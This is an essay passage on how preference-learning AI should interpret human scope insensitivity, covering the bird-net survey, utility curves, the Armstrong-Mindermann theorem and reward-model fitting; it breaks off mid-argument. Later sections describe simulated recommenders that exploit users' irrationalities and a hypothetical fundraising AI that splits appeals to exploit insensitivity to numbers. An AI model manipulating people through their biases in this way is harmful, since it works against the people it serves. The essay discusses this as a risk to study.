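# What preference learners should infer about AI objectives from human scope insensitivity

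## What scope insensitivity is and why a value-learning AI must interpret it

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people place on a good or a harm to grow much more slowly than its quantity. The best-known example involves migrating waterfowl in the southwestern United States, which die when they mistake uncovered ponds of waste oil for water and land in them. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey that asked people how much they would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. Three groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average offer by only 10%.

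Answers like these pose a problem for value learning, in which an AI infers its objective from human choices, statements or feedback instead of being given it. A preference learner (the AI or algorithm that does the inferring) has to decide what the flat offers mean. People may care very little about the 2,001st bird, or they may care about every bird but give dollar figures that don't reflect it. An AI that misinterprets the offers may seem to work well on small decisions and then act badly on large ones.

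### The surveys

Exxon paid for the bird study and had an obvious interest in evidence that contingent valuation fails. In this method, researchers ask people what they would pay for things no market sells. The company expected a damages claim based on it after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. But Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in a 2010 foreword that Exxon put no pressure on the team, and William Desvousges recalled expecting the survey to pass the test easily.

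The team recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia and randomly gave each of them one version of the questionnaire, so nobody saw the other two numbers. They then excluded about 29 percent of the answers: non-numeric replies, zeros given in protest, sums above a quarter of the person's income, and statistical outliers. The median remaining offer was $25 in all three groups, and the groups did not differ significantly. Offers varied a lot within each group, so a modest real effect could have gone undetected. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the true rise between the smallest and the largest number of birds could be as much as a bit under $40, whereas proportional valuation would have raised the $80 to $8,000.

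In a companion experiment on oil spills, people who named their own figure offered more, on average, to limit damage from small spills than another group offered to limit damage from all spills, including small ones.

Other researchers found the same flatness with other goods. McFadden and Leonard reported in 1993 that residents of four western US states offered just 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect only one. That figure is widely repeated, usually by way of *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), which presents it alongside several similar results. One way to compare these results is to assume that offers grow as a power of the quantity. An exponent of 1 would mean that offers are proportional to the quantity, 0.5 that they follow its square root, and 0 that the quantity makes no difference.

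| What people valued | Quantity multiplied by | Offer multiplied by | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Reduction in risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 | about 4 | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented (UK) | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |

Each exponent is estimated from only two points, so the second decimal is unreliable. Still, all four are well below 0.5, the exponent of a square root, and they differ by a factor of ten. A learner that tried to fit a single human curve for quantities would find a different curve for each good.

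### One bird stands for all of them

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call judgment by prototype. The story about the ponds probably calls up a picture of "an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape". People's feelings about that picture determine how much they offer, and the picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying.

Tasks unrelated to charity also support this explanation. People who judge statistical evidence pay too little attention to sample size. People who look back on a painful episode mostly ignore how long it lasted, and adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make the whole episode seem less bad. It would be strange to infer from this that they want extra pain. In each case, people judge the whole set by a typical instance and neglect the set's size.

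People do not always ignore quantity completely. They respond to it when something draws their attention to it and they have a standard for telling a large number from a small one. In unpublished work that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read that the population of a species in a nature preserve had fallen by a given percentage, then decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to restoring it. They diverted more when the species was more appealing and when the decline was deeper, but the two effects were additive, so a deeper decline raised the amount by about as much for an unloved species as for a well-loved one. If people were multiplying the worth of an animal by the number lost, a deeper decline should have raised the amount more for the well-loved species.

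Economists who defend contingent valuation dispute how serious the problem is. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, argue that careful design and implementation can resolve many of the method's alleged problems. Boyle's foreword makes the related point that a person who sees only one level of harm faces a harder task than a shopper who can compare alternatives (psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation). Kahneman and colleagues reply that insensitivity follows from general rules of human judgment and that small changes of method will not remove it. Either answer poses a problem for a preference learner. If better questions produce steeper curves, the curve an AI learns depends partly on who wrote the questions.

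Kahneman and colleagues take the more radical view that the dollar answers express attitudes rather than economic preferences. If that's right, a learner that fits a curve to the answers has measured how strongly people feel about an oiled bird, from which it may learn very little about how they would trade birds against anything else.

### Linear, concave and bounded utility

To see what is at stake, it helps to be precise about the curves. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that uses one picks the option with the highest expected value of that number: each possible outcome's utility, weighted by its probability, all added up. Let *n* be the number of lives saved. Here are the shapes that matter:

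- Linear aggregation counts every unit equally, so that a thousand lives are worth a thousand times one life: u(n) = n.
- Under concave utility each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is an example: u(n) = √n.
- Bounded utility never exceeds some finite ceiling, however large the quantity. An example is u(n) = n/(n + 1,000), which climbs towards 1 and never gets there.

The bounded example is also concave, but people's valuations can flatten out without having a ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), an essay that treats the whole pattern as an error, describes the usual finding as a linear rise in willingness to pay for an exponential rise in scope. This relationship is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in birds adds the same number of dollars. A logarithm gets very flat but has no ceiling, so some number of birds is worth more than any given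 sum. No finite set of survey answers could establish a ceiling anyway, because one can always extend a flattening curve past the last data point with or without a limit.

Suppose an AI must choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000, with nobody saved if the gamble fails.

| Utility function | 1,000 lives for certain | 2% chance of 100,000 lives | Choice |
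|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 1,000 | 2,000 | Gamble |
| Square root, √n | 31.6 | 6.3 | Certain rescue |
| Bounded, n/(n + 1,000) | 0.5 | 0.02 | Certain rescue |

The scores are comparable only within a row. The linear AI takes the gamble, which has a 98% chance of saving nobody. The other two choose the certain rescue, even though the gamble would save twice as many people on average.

The square-root and bounded functions agree here, but they diverge if the prize grows. With the chance held at 2 percent, the linear AI accepts the gamble once it offers more than 50,000 lives, and the square-root AI accepts above 2.5 million. The bounded AI never accepts, because even an infinite prize would give the gamble an expected score of at most 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the sure option. A logarithmic AI, using ln(1 + n), would accept only at around 10^150 lives, so in any realistic case it behaves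 as if it had a ceiling.

When the choice is smaller, between saving one life for certain and a 2 percent chance of saving a hundred, the linear AI still gambles. The bounded AI now gambles too, because its curve is almost straight near zero, which gives the gamble an expected utility of about 0.0018 against 0.0010 for the certain option. So a learner that saw only small choices like this could not tell the two functions apart. It could learn either one and pass every test at that scale, and the difference would show only when thousands of lives depended on the answer.

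None of the people surveyed in the malls faced a gamble, which complicates what a learner can infer from their answers. In expected utility theory, a single curve describes both how much additional units matter and how much risk is worth taking to get them. If a learner bases its curve on what people offered for a fixed number of birds, then uses it to evaluate gambles with a low chance of success, it assumes that human attitudes to quantity and to risk have the same shape.

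### A preference to respect or a bias to correct

If the flat offers show a real preference, people value the first birds a great deal and later ones much less, and an AI acting for them should do the same. The offers may instead be a mistake, because the image of an oiled bird distracted people who value each bird about equally, or would if they thought about the number. In that case, the AI should correct the offers towards linear aggregation rather than copy them.

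Readers of *Scope Insensitivity* also raised several more ordinary explanations in the comments. One pointed out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans probably can't afford $1,000,000 to save 100,000. Others suggested that people think about the fraction of birds saved, or that they assume a bigger rescue will have more donors and so offer the same fair share each time.

The budget explanation accounts for little of the bird study's result. Kahneman and colleagues note that the sums are too small for income to matter much. Nor would a household budget prevent someone who offers $88 for 200,000 birds from offering a proportionate 88 cents for 2,000. They also doubt that saving some of a good leaves people with less need for the rest. Reminding people of substitutes barely changes their answers. And Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted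 lakes than those of one region. If reduced need explained this, cleaning a small subset of the lakes would have to satisfy nearly all of the public's demand for clean ones. The fair-share explanation is harder to dismiss. If it is correct, the offers reflect how people expect to split a bill, and a learner should not treat them as a measure of what birds are worth.

The right interpretation may also depend on which good is being valued. Diminishing value is mostly sensible for money, because a second thousand dollars usually does less for a person than the first, which went on whatever they needed most. An AI that "corrected" this towards linearity would stake its owner's entire savings on a coin flip that paid slightly better than double. Lives seem different, because the thousandth person rescued has as much to lose as the first, which is the starting point of the argument for adding lives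 up. The oil-pond survey mixes the two, since respondents were asked about animals' lives and answered in dollars. A preference learner that fits one curve to both could easily take reckless risks with people's savings or place almost no value on preventing the thousandth death.

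## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias

A thousand survey replies can't show whether people care little about the 2,001st bird or misjudge the number, and a million observed choices couldn't either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what the person values.

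### Planners and rewards

The proof comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and tries to recover the goals behind them. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward R is a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, and represents how much the person values taking that action there. The planner p turns the reward into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in every situation. A perfectly rational planner picks the actions that bring the most reward over time, and a biased planner sometimes picks others. If the learner observes the policy π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the observations when

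p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given. With this planner, a reward for saving birds and a reward for drowning them in oil both produce π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

An AI in this position can't do much to limit the damage either. Its regret under a given reward is the gap, measured by that reward, between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. This is because, for any reward R, the AI's regret under R and its regret under the opposite reward, −R, add up to the full distance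 between the best and worst achievable results, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. The bound is a worst case over all rewards, including ones that nobody would attribute to a shopper in Georgia, so it isn't an estimate of how much an AI would probably lose by misreading the bird offers.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Applied to the people in the malls, they look like this:

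- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless. People care about nothing and named their dollar figures anyway.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. People who offered $80 wanted to say "$80" for its own sake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. People hated naming those figures and are perfectly self-defeating.

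An AI that adopted the first pair would have no reason to do anything. An AI that adopted the second would try to keep people doing exactly what they already do, and one that adopted the third would try to stop them from doing it.

### Three sensible explanations of the bird offers

Nobody believes the degenerate pairs. But the same problem arises among explanations that people do believe. Treat the three average offers ($80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000) as the behaviour to explain. Here are three pairs that fit:

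- **Concave value with a rational planner.** Saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 to people and saving 200,000 is worth $88. They said what they meant.
- **Linear value with a planner that compresses numbers.** Each bird is worth 4 cents, but the planner handles 20,000 birds as if there were 1,950 and 200,000 as if there were 2,200. Multiplying by 4 cents gives the offers exactly.
- **Value placed on the act of giving.** Contributing to a good cause is worth about $82, whatever the number of birds. The differences between the groups are chance, which is believable because they were not statistically significant.

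Suppose an AI gives to charity on such a person's behalf and must choose one of three funds. A $10 gift to the first will save no birds, because someone drained its ponds last year. A $30 gift to the second will save 2,000 birds, and a $60 gift to the third will save 200,000. The table shows the value of each gift minus its cost.

| What the person values | $10, no birds | $30, 2,000 birds | $60, 200,000 birds | AI's choice |
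|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with concave value | −$10 | $50 | $28 | Second fund |
| Birds, at 4 cents each | −$10 | $50 | $7,940 | Third fund |
| The act of giving | $72 | $52 | $22 | First fund |

The AI makes a different choice in each row, although all three rows fit the survey.

If people who knew about the drained ponds refused to give to the first fund, the learner would have to drop the third explanation or revise it so that giving is satisfying only when it saves at least one bird. But the learner can't separate the first two explanations by watching people. A person who values every bird at 4 cents but treats 200,000 birds as 2,200 will pick the second fund, just like a person with concave value, and the two will make the same choices for every other number of birds. They differ only in what an AI that doesn't compress numbers this way should do for them.

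Even if the second explanation is right, a learner could not infer what a bird is worth from behaviour alone. The figure of 4 cents assumes that people grasp 2,000 correctly and underestimate the larger numbers. If they instead grasp 200,000 correctly and overestimate the smaller numbers, each bird is worth about 0.044 cents, and the right price for saving 2,000 is 88 cents rather than $80. "Correcting" people towards linear aggregation could therefore mean spending far more on large rescues or far less on small ones.

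### Simplicity does not break the tie

Scientists often face this sort of problem, and they usually solve it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, surprisingly, that this doesn't work here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Adding one instruction, "apply p to R", turns a program for any compatible pair (p, R) into a program for the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit, because a program for the behaviour needs only a line or two more to produce one of them. Favouring simpler explanations therefore ranks these absurd pairs at or near the top.

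A sensible pair of planner and reward probably takes longer to describe than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify how strongly each bias distorts each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what the person will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this claim with arguments but present it as a conjecture. It could be wrong if human brains contain something like a reward and a planner, and the shortest program for human behaviour computes both. Even then, the sensible pair would only be about as short as the degenerate ones. It would also be about as short as a pair that reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, which produces the same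 behaviour and takes only a few more characters to write down.

A value-learning AI keeps the reward it infers and discards the planner, so it matters a great deal which parts of the behaviour it attributes to each. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and simplicity may not single out the true split there either, but two splits that make the same predictions serve a physicist equally well.

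For the bird offers, the concave and compression explanations are almost equally simple. Both contain the same flat curve, which the concave explanation puts in the reward and the compression explanation puts in the planner. Adding other goods, such as wilderness areas and road injuries, doesn't favour the compression explanation. The flatness varied by a factor of ten between goods, so a single quirk in how people handle numbers won't fit them all. Even if it did, a single concave curve shared by many values would be just as simple.

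### What could break the tie

The theorem has two premises: the learner observes only behaviour, and any planner is allowed. Relaxing either one changes the problem.

Asking people what they value provides more evidence, but their answers are also behaviour, so a policy includes them too. If someone who offered $88 for 200,000 birds also says that every bird matters equally, the compression explanation becomes more plausible. But the learner still has to decide whether the person reported a value or repeated something that sounds good. The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses using people's statements in this way and acknowledges that people sometimes lie or mislead.

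Looking inside the head would add evidence that behaviour lacks, but that evidence also has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls with a hand that loses only if her opponent Bob has one particular pair of tens. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he would. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. This works only if the variable named "card estimate" does estimate cards, and brains have no labelled variables. Suppose a neuroscientist found one signal that rises in proportion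 to the number of birds and a later one that levels off. The first could be the person's true valuation, which the second distorts, or it could simply register the number, while the second is how much the person cares.

The other solution is to restrict which planners the learner considers. Researchers most often assume that people are rational apart from some random noise. Under this assumption, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) showed that observing two experts who pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to an added constant. The assumption can also be useful without being exactly true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million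 Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. For the birds, though, assuming a rational planner rules out the compression explanation before the learner has seen any data.

A learner that considers a short list of planners still can't tell a preference from a bias by behaviour alone. Suppose the programmer has it start by giving the concave and compression explanations a 50 percent chance each. Every offer it sees is equally probable under both, so the probabilities will still be 50 percent after a million offers. If the programmer had chosen 90 and 10 percent instead, those wouldn't change either.

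Armstrong and Mindermann call such guesses normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone. Examples include "people mean what they say when they are calm", "this brain signal is the value" and "people are nearly rational". In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare these assumptions to the labelled examples that a partly supervised learning program needs. They think a complete list of them would be far too long to write by hand.

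People make judgements like this about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share many normative assumptions, but they note that the agreement is patchy. In a 1974 study of a pair of gambles called the Allais paradox, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A learner that relies on human judgement about what counts as a bias will do well where nearly everyone agrees, as with anchoring. Offers to pay for saving birds that stay flat as the number of birds rises are a harder case, because experts disagree about them too.

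A deeper worry is that people may have no reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, and points out that people construct many preferences as they go and hold some values they can't trade off against each other. This fits well with Kahneman and colleagues' view that the offers to pay for saving birds express attitudes. If they're right, the shoppers had no settled price per bird for their planners to distort, and a learner that picks a normative assumption is partly deciding what the shoppers value.

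### Methods that model biases explicitly

Several groups have built learners that allow for particular biases. These learners show how much a good normative assumption can achieve, but they do little to settle whether scope insensitivity in the case of the birds reflects a preference or a bias.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In their simulated town, a person walks past a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. The learner calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and impatience explains the route. Given two donut choices and one café choice, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because someone who plans to eat well and then weakens near the donuts would behave like this. A learner without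 temptation in its model inferred that the person preferred donuts. Human volunteers who were asked to explain similar walks also gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. This is a good check on whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. The model also doesn't include any bias about quantity.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. They simulated people moving around small grids with five biases, none of which concerned quantity: two forms of impatience, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. One version of their learner first trained on 7,000 examples in which it knew the true reward. Another began by assuming that people are close to optimal and then adjusted.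 Acting on the rewards these versions inferred earned, on average, about 89 and 86 percent of the maximum respectively, compared with 80 percent for a learner that assumed noisy rationality and 67 percent for one that assumed perfect rationality. Without its near-optimal starting point, the second version's score fell to about 3 percent, roughly as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

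The neural network's planning was imprecise. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a learner with an exact model of that person's planning scored 98 percent, against about 87 percent for the network version with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that imprecise planning lowered performance more than learning the biases improved it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. This method came close to the best possible score on a benchmark from Shah and colleagues, but it also needs examples with known rewards, and the people it is later used on must behave like those in its training data.

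Researchers don't know the true value people place on saving birds. They could create known rewards in a game by paying volunteers a fixed sum for every token they save, then check whether the volunteers still treat 200,000 tokens like 2,000. If they did, that would be decent evidence for a general tendency to compress numbers. But using it to correct people's offers to pay for saving birds would require assuming that people plan the same way for tokens and birds. Shah and colleagues make an assumption of this kind, and warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

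Of these methods, only the one in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) includes scope insensitivity. The paper simulates people with many kinds of bias and measures how well a learner can recover the reward when it knows which bias is present. For nearly every kind, some strength of the bias made people's choices more informative than perfectly rational ones. For example, a short-sighted driver swerves or stays in lane depending on how much they care about speed, while a rational driver merges in the same way regardless. The exception, which never improved inference, was a bias that replaces each positive reward r with log(1 + r) and does something similar to losses. It is also the bias most like the flat bird offers. It probably didn't help because it brings different rewards closer together, so choices reveal less about them.

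Chan and colleagues note that planning with a transformed reward is mathematically equivalent to having that reward in the first place. Their learner could tell compression from concave value only because they had decided in advance that r was the true reward and the logarithm was the mistake. If they had decided the opposite, the simulated people would have made the same choices. They give a related reason for not using real volunteers, which is that an experimenter who is wrong about people's biases will also be wrong about what those people want.

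Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether, but that getting the type of bias right and its strength wrong was often good enough. However, Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that in some settings even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. These findings are compatible, since the first describes average results in small simulations and the second a worst case. Chan and colleagues' finding about bias strength doesn't help much with flat offers, because the type of bias is itself in dispute.

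### Results from 2026

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, while an AI sees only their choices. Some users perceive successes and failures through a fixed distorting filter. The paper proves that such a user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different odds of success. In its simulations, every method of telling the two apart was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

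Biechy and colleagues also found a way to detect one kind of bias. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe, so an AI can expose the bias by making their favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations this took 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes like this, and the test can fail completely for a fixed filter. A person who always compresses large numbers in the same way seems closer to the fixed filter than to confirmation bias. The match is only partial because the AI in their model never sees the true results, whereas a learner that reads the bird survey knows how many birds were at stake.

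*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when experts are slightly mistaken about their own goal, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It argues that the learner should use the particular responses to adjust how rational it assumes a person to be, because distrusting a whole scenario also discards the judgements of people who avoided the bias. In the bird example, someone would first have to identify which offers avoided it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. A learner could then track how people's offers change with experience, but it would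 also have to assume that the later offers are the better guide.

### The danger of learning biases without values

An AI can do harm by mistaking a bias for a value, but Gorman and Armstrong argue that it can also do harm by correctly learning people's biases before it has learned what they value. Such an AI can only exploit people's biases because it doesn't know what they want, whereas an AI that knows only their preferences has to offer them something they want.

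They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, and five exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A recommender that knew everything about the user succeeded about 77 percent of the time. One that chose what the user would most enjoy succeeded 46 percent of the time. On a scale where zero means the user would have been equally happy doing something else, the first left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. Among the recommenders that pursued viewing, those that began by knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm, and those that began by knowing only the irrationalities started out by exploiting them as much as possible.

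The model partly assumes its conclusion, since it defines exploiting an irrationality as worth nothing to the user. As the recommenders learned more, all those whose goal was viewing converged on the same harmful behaviour, whatever they had known at first. This suggests that a system's goal matters more than the order in which it learns. The order still matters for an AI whose goal is unfinished, and Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching it values directly instead of having it learn biases first and deduce values from them. By contrast, the version of Shah and colleagues' method that uses known rewards learns the planner first.

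Scope insensitivity would be easy to exploit. Suppose a fundraising AI had learned that a story about oiled birds brings in about $80 however many birds the money saves. It could split one appeal for 2,000 birds into a hundred appeals for 20 birds each, send them to different people, and raise perhaps $8,000 instead of $80 for the same rescue. It could do this without any estimate of what people think a bird is worth.

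## How the learning method shapes the utility curve

A preference learner can't distinguish a preference from a bias using behaviour alone, but it still has to fit a utility function of some shape. Programmers often decide that shape without noticing, when they choose a formula for some other reason.

### Choices between sure things give only an order

Suppose a person always picks the option that saves more lives, and no option involves any risk. Every utility function that rises with the number of lives saved, n, fits these choices. Examples include the linear function n, √n, n/(n + 1,000), and n², which makes each life worth more than the one before.

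Choices like these show which of two outcomes is better (ordinal information) but not how much better it is (cardinal information). An AI needs cardinal information to evaluate a gamble, because it has to weight each outcome's utility by its probability. The linear, square-root and bounded AIs that disagreed about a 2 percent chance of saving 100,000 people would agree on every choice between sure rescues.

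A learner can infer more from offers of money, but still not enough to determine which risks an AI should take. Let v(n) be the dollars a person would give up to save n birds, and let m be the money the person has left. If the offers don't depend on wealth, the total v(n) + m correctly ranks every combination of birds and money that is certain to occur. The square and the logarithm of that total give the same ranking, but the three functions would lead an AI to take different risks.

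In the first version of *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models' preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) said that coherent preferences fix a utility function except for its scale and starting point, which would make the gaps between scores meaningful. In the later conference version, they say that the function is unique only "up to monotonic transformations", so any stretching that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well. The later statement is correct for choices without risk.

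So if a learner ends up with a curve, the curvature must come from something other than the order. The source may be people's inconsistency, their choices between gambles, or the learner's designer.

### Turning inconsistency into a curve

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback often begin with a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

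P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula gives two options with equal scores a 50 percent chance each of being chosen, and gives an option with a one-point lead about a 73 percent chance. Training sets the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. An option chosen 99 percent of the time gets a bigger lead than one chosen 60 percent of the time, so the method treats how often people choose an option as a measure of how much better it is.

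Suppose people choose between saving N lives and saving 2N lives, and they pick the larger number 90 percent of the time, whatever N is.

- A 90 percent chance means odds of 9 to 1, so r(2N) − r(N) = ln 9, or about 2.20.
- This holds at every N, so going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds as many points as going from one life to two.
- The simplest curve that gains a fixed amount with every doubling is a logarithm: r(N) = (ln 9 / ln 2) × ln N, or about 3.17 ln N, plus a constant.

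This derivation doesn't use any fact about what people value. The learner would infer 3.17 ln N if people valued every life equally but misread the question one time in ten. It would infer the same curve if nine people in ten always picked the larger number and the tenth always picked the smaller for reasons of their own, or if people really did care less about each additional life.

The curve determines which risks the AI takes. An AI that maximises this score is indifferent between saving 1,000 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 100 or 10,000, because ln 1,000 is halfway between ln 100 and ln 10,000. The gamble saves 5,050 people on average. The AI would be indifferent whatever the size of the factor, which would have been 0.58 instead of 3.17 if people had picked the larger number 60 percent of the time, and 6.63 if they had picked it 99 percent of the time.

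A linear score can't reproduce the same choices. If it gave a 90 percent chance of choosing two lives over one, it would put 2,000 lives 2,197 points ahead of 1,000. The chance of choosing 1,000 would then be about 1 in 10^954. A single careless click on the smaller number would be very strong evidence against such a score, so training flattens the curve.

The flattening depends on assuming that errors are equally large at every scale, which is probably untrue of people's errors about numbers. People can easily tell 1 from 2 but struggle to tell 1,001 from 1,002. Suppose a person values every life equally but perceives each option with a random error, typically about 35 percent of its size. This person also picks 2N over N about 90 percent of the time at every N. A learner that allowed for such errors could recover a linear curve, and an AI using that curve would take the gamble. Comparisons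 at other ratios, such as 10 to 1, could help the learner choose between the two assumptions about errors, but only if the programmer had included both.

If people were perfectly consistent and always picked the larger number, training would keep pushing the scores apart, because no finite gap would be big enough to fit their choices exactly. The final curve would then depend on when training stopped, or on any penalty the programmer had set for large scores.

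The curve's shape also depends on which number in the formula a designer treats as the value. The Bradley-Terry model can be written with a weight w = e^r for each option, so that A wins with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). In the example, N lives have a weight of N^3.17, and 2N lives weigh nine times as much as N. An AI that maximised expected weight would take the gamble, since its curve gets steeper as the numbers grow. The same choices and formula therefore produce a concave curve if the value is r and a steeply convex one if it is w.

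Researchers have made something like this substitution. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) discusses a kidney-exchange program by Freedman and colleagues that learned weights for eight types of patient from the choices of 289 online workers. The program added up these weights to break ties between sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, that doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much.

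### Turning gambles into a curve

Choices between gambles give cardinal information more directly. A learner can set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and of saving 10,000 people at 1, then ask a person what chance of saving 10,000, with nobody saved otherwise, would be just as good as saving 1,000 for certain. In expected utility theory, the answer is the utility of saving 1,000. An answer of 10 percent fits the linear curve, and one of about 32 percent fits the square-root curve. Repeating the question with other numbers traces out the whole curve, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

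The curve's meaning is less clear. Someone who insists on 32 percent may think the later lives matter less, or may value them all equally and dislike the risk of saving nobody. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the standard theory doesn't link these two attitudes, although people commonly suppose it does. On their account, a person's caution depends on both the declining value of extra money and an independent attitude to "pure risk". Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, similarly describes utility as a hybrid of how good outcomes are and how a person feels about risk in that goodness.

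A square-root curve could therefore belong to any of these four people:

| How good saving n lives is | Attitude to risk in that goodness | Resulting utility | How many times better 10,000 sure lives are than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | Neutral | √n | 10 |
| n | Averse (takes the square root) | √n | 100 |
| n^(3/4) | Mildly averse (takes the 2/3 power) | √n | 32 |
| n^(1/4) | Risk-seeking (squares it) | √n | 3.2 |

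All four people make identical choices in every gamble over lives. But suppose an AI has to decide how much to spend on a rescue that is certain to work. For the person in the second row, saving 10,000 people is a hundred times as good as saving 100, so the AI should be willing to give up far more to save the 10,000 for that person than for the person in the fourth row. A learner that treats the utility curve as a measure of goodness assumes that everybody belongs in the first row.

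Dietrich thinks that, given some working hypotheses he considers natural, one can separate goodness from risk attitude using only ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their own comparisons of how well off they would be. A learner that adopted these hypotheses would be making a normative assumption, though perhaps a reasonable one.

An AI that acts for many people also needs a rule for combining their preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding up their utilities. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi implicitly assumed that society should be neutral about risk in welfare, even when its members are cautious. Dietrich's alternative adopts their average attitude to risk. An AI could follow either rule after learning the same utility curves.

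### How small bets produce an absurd ceiling

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The diminishing marginal value of money is a poor explanation for this because it has absurd consequences at larger stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a person with concave utility would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the same person must refuse an even bet that risks $1,000, however large the prize.

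To see why, call the harm of losing $100 from the person's present wealth 100 points.

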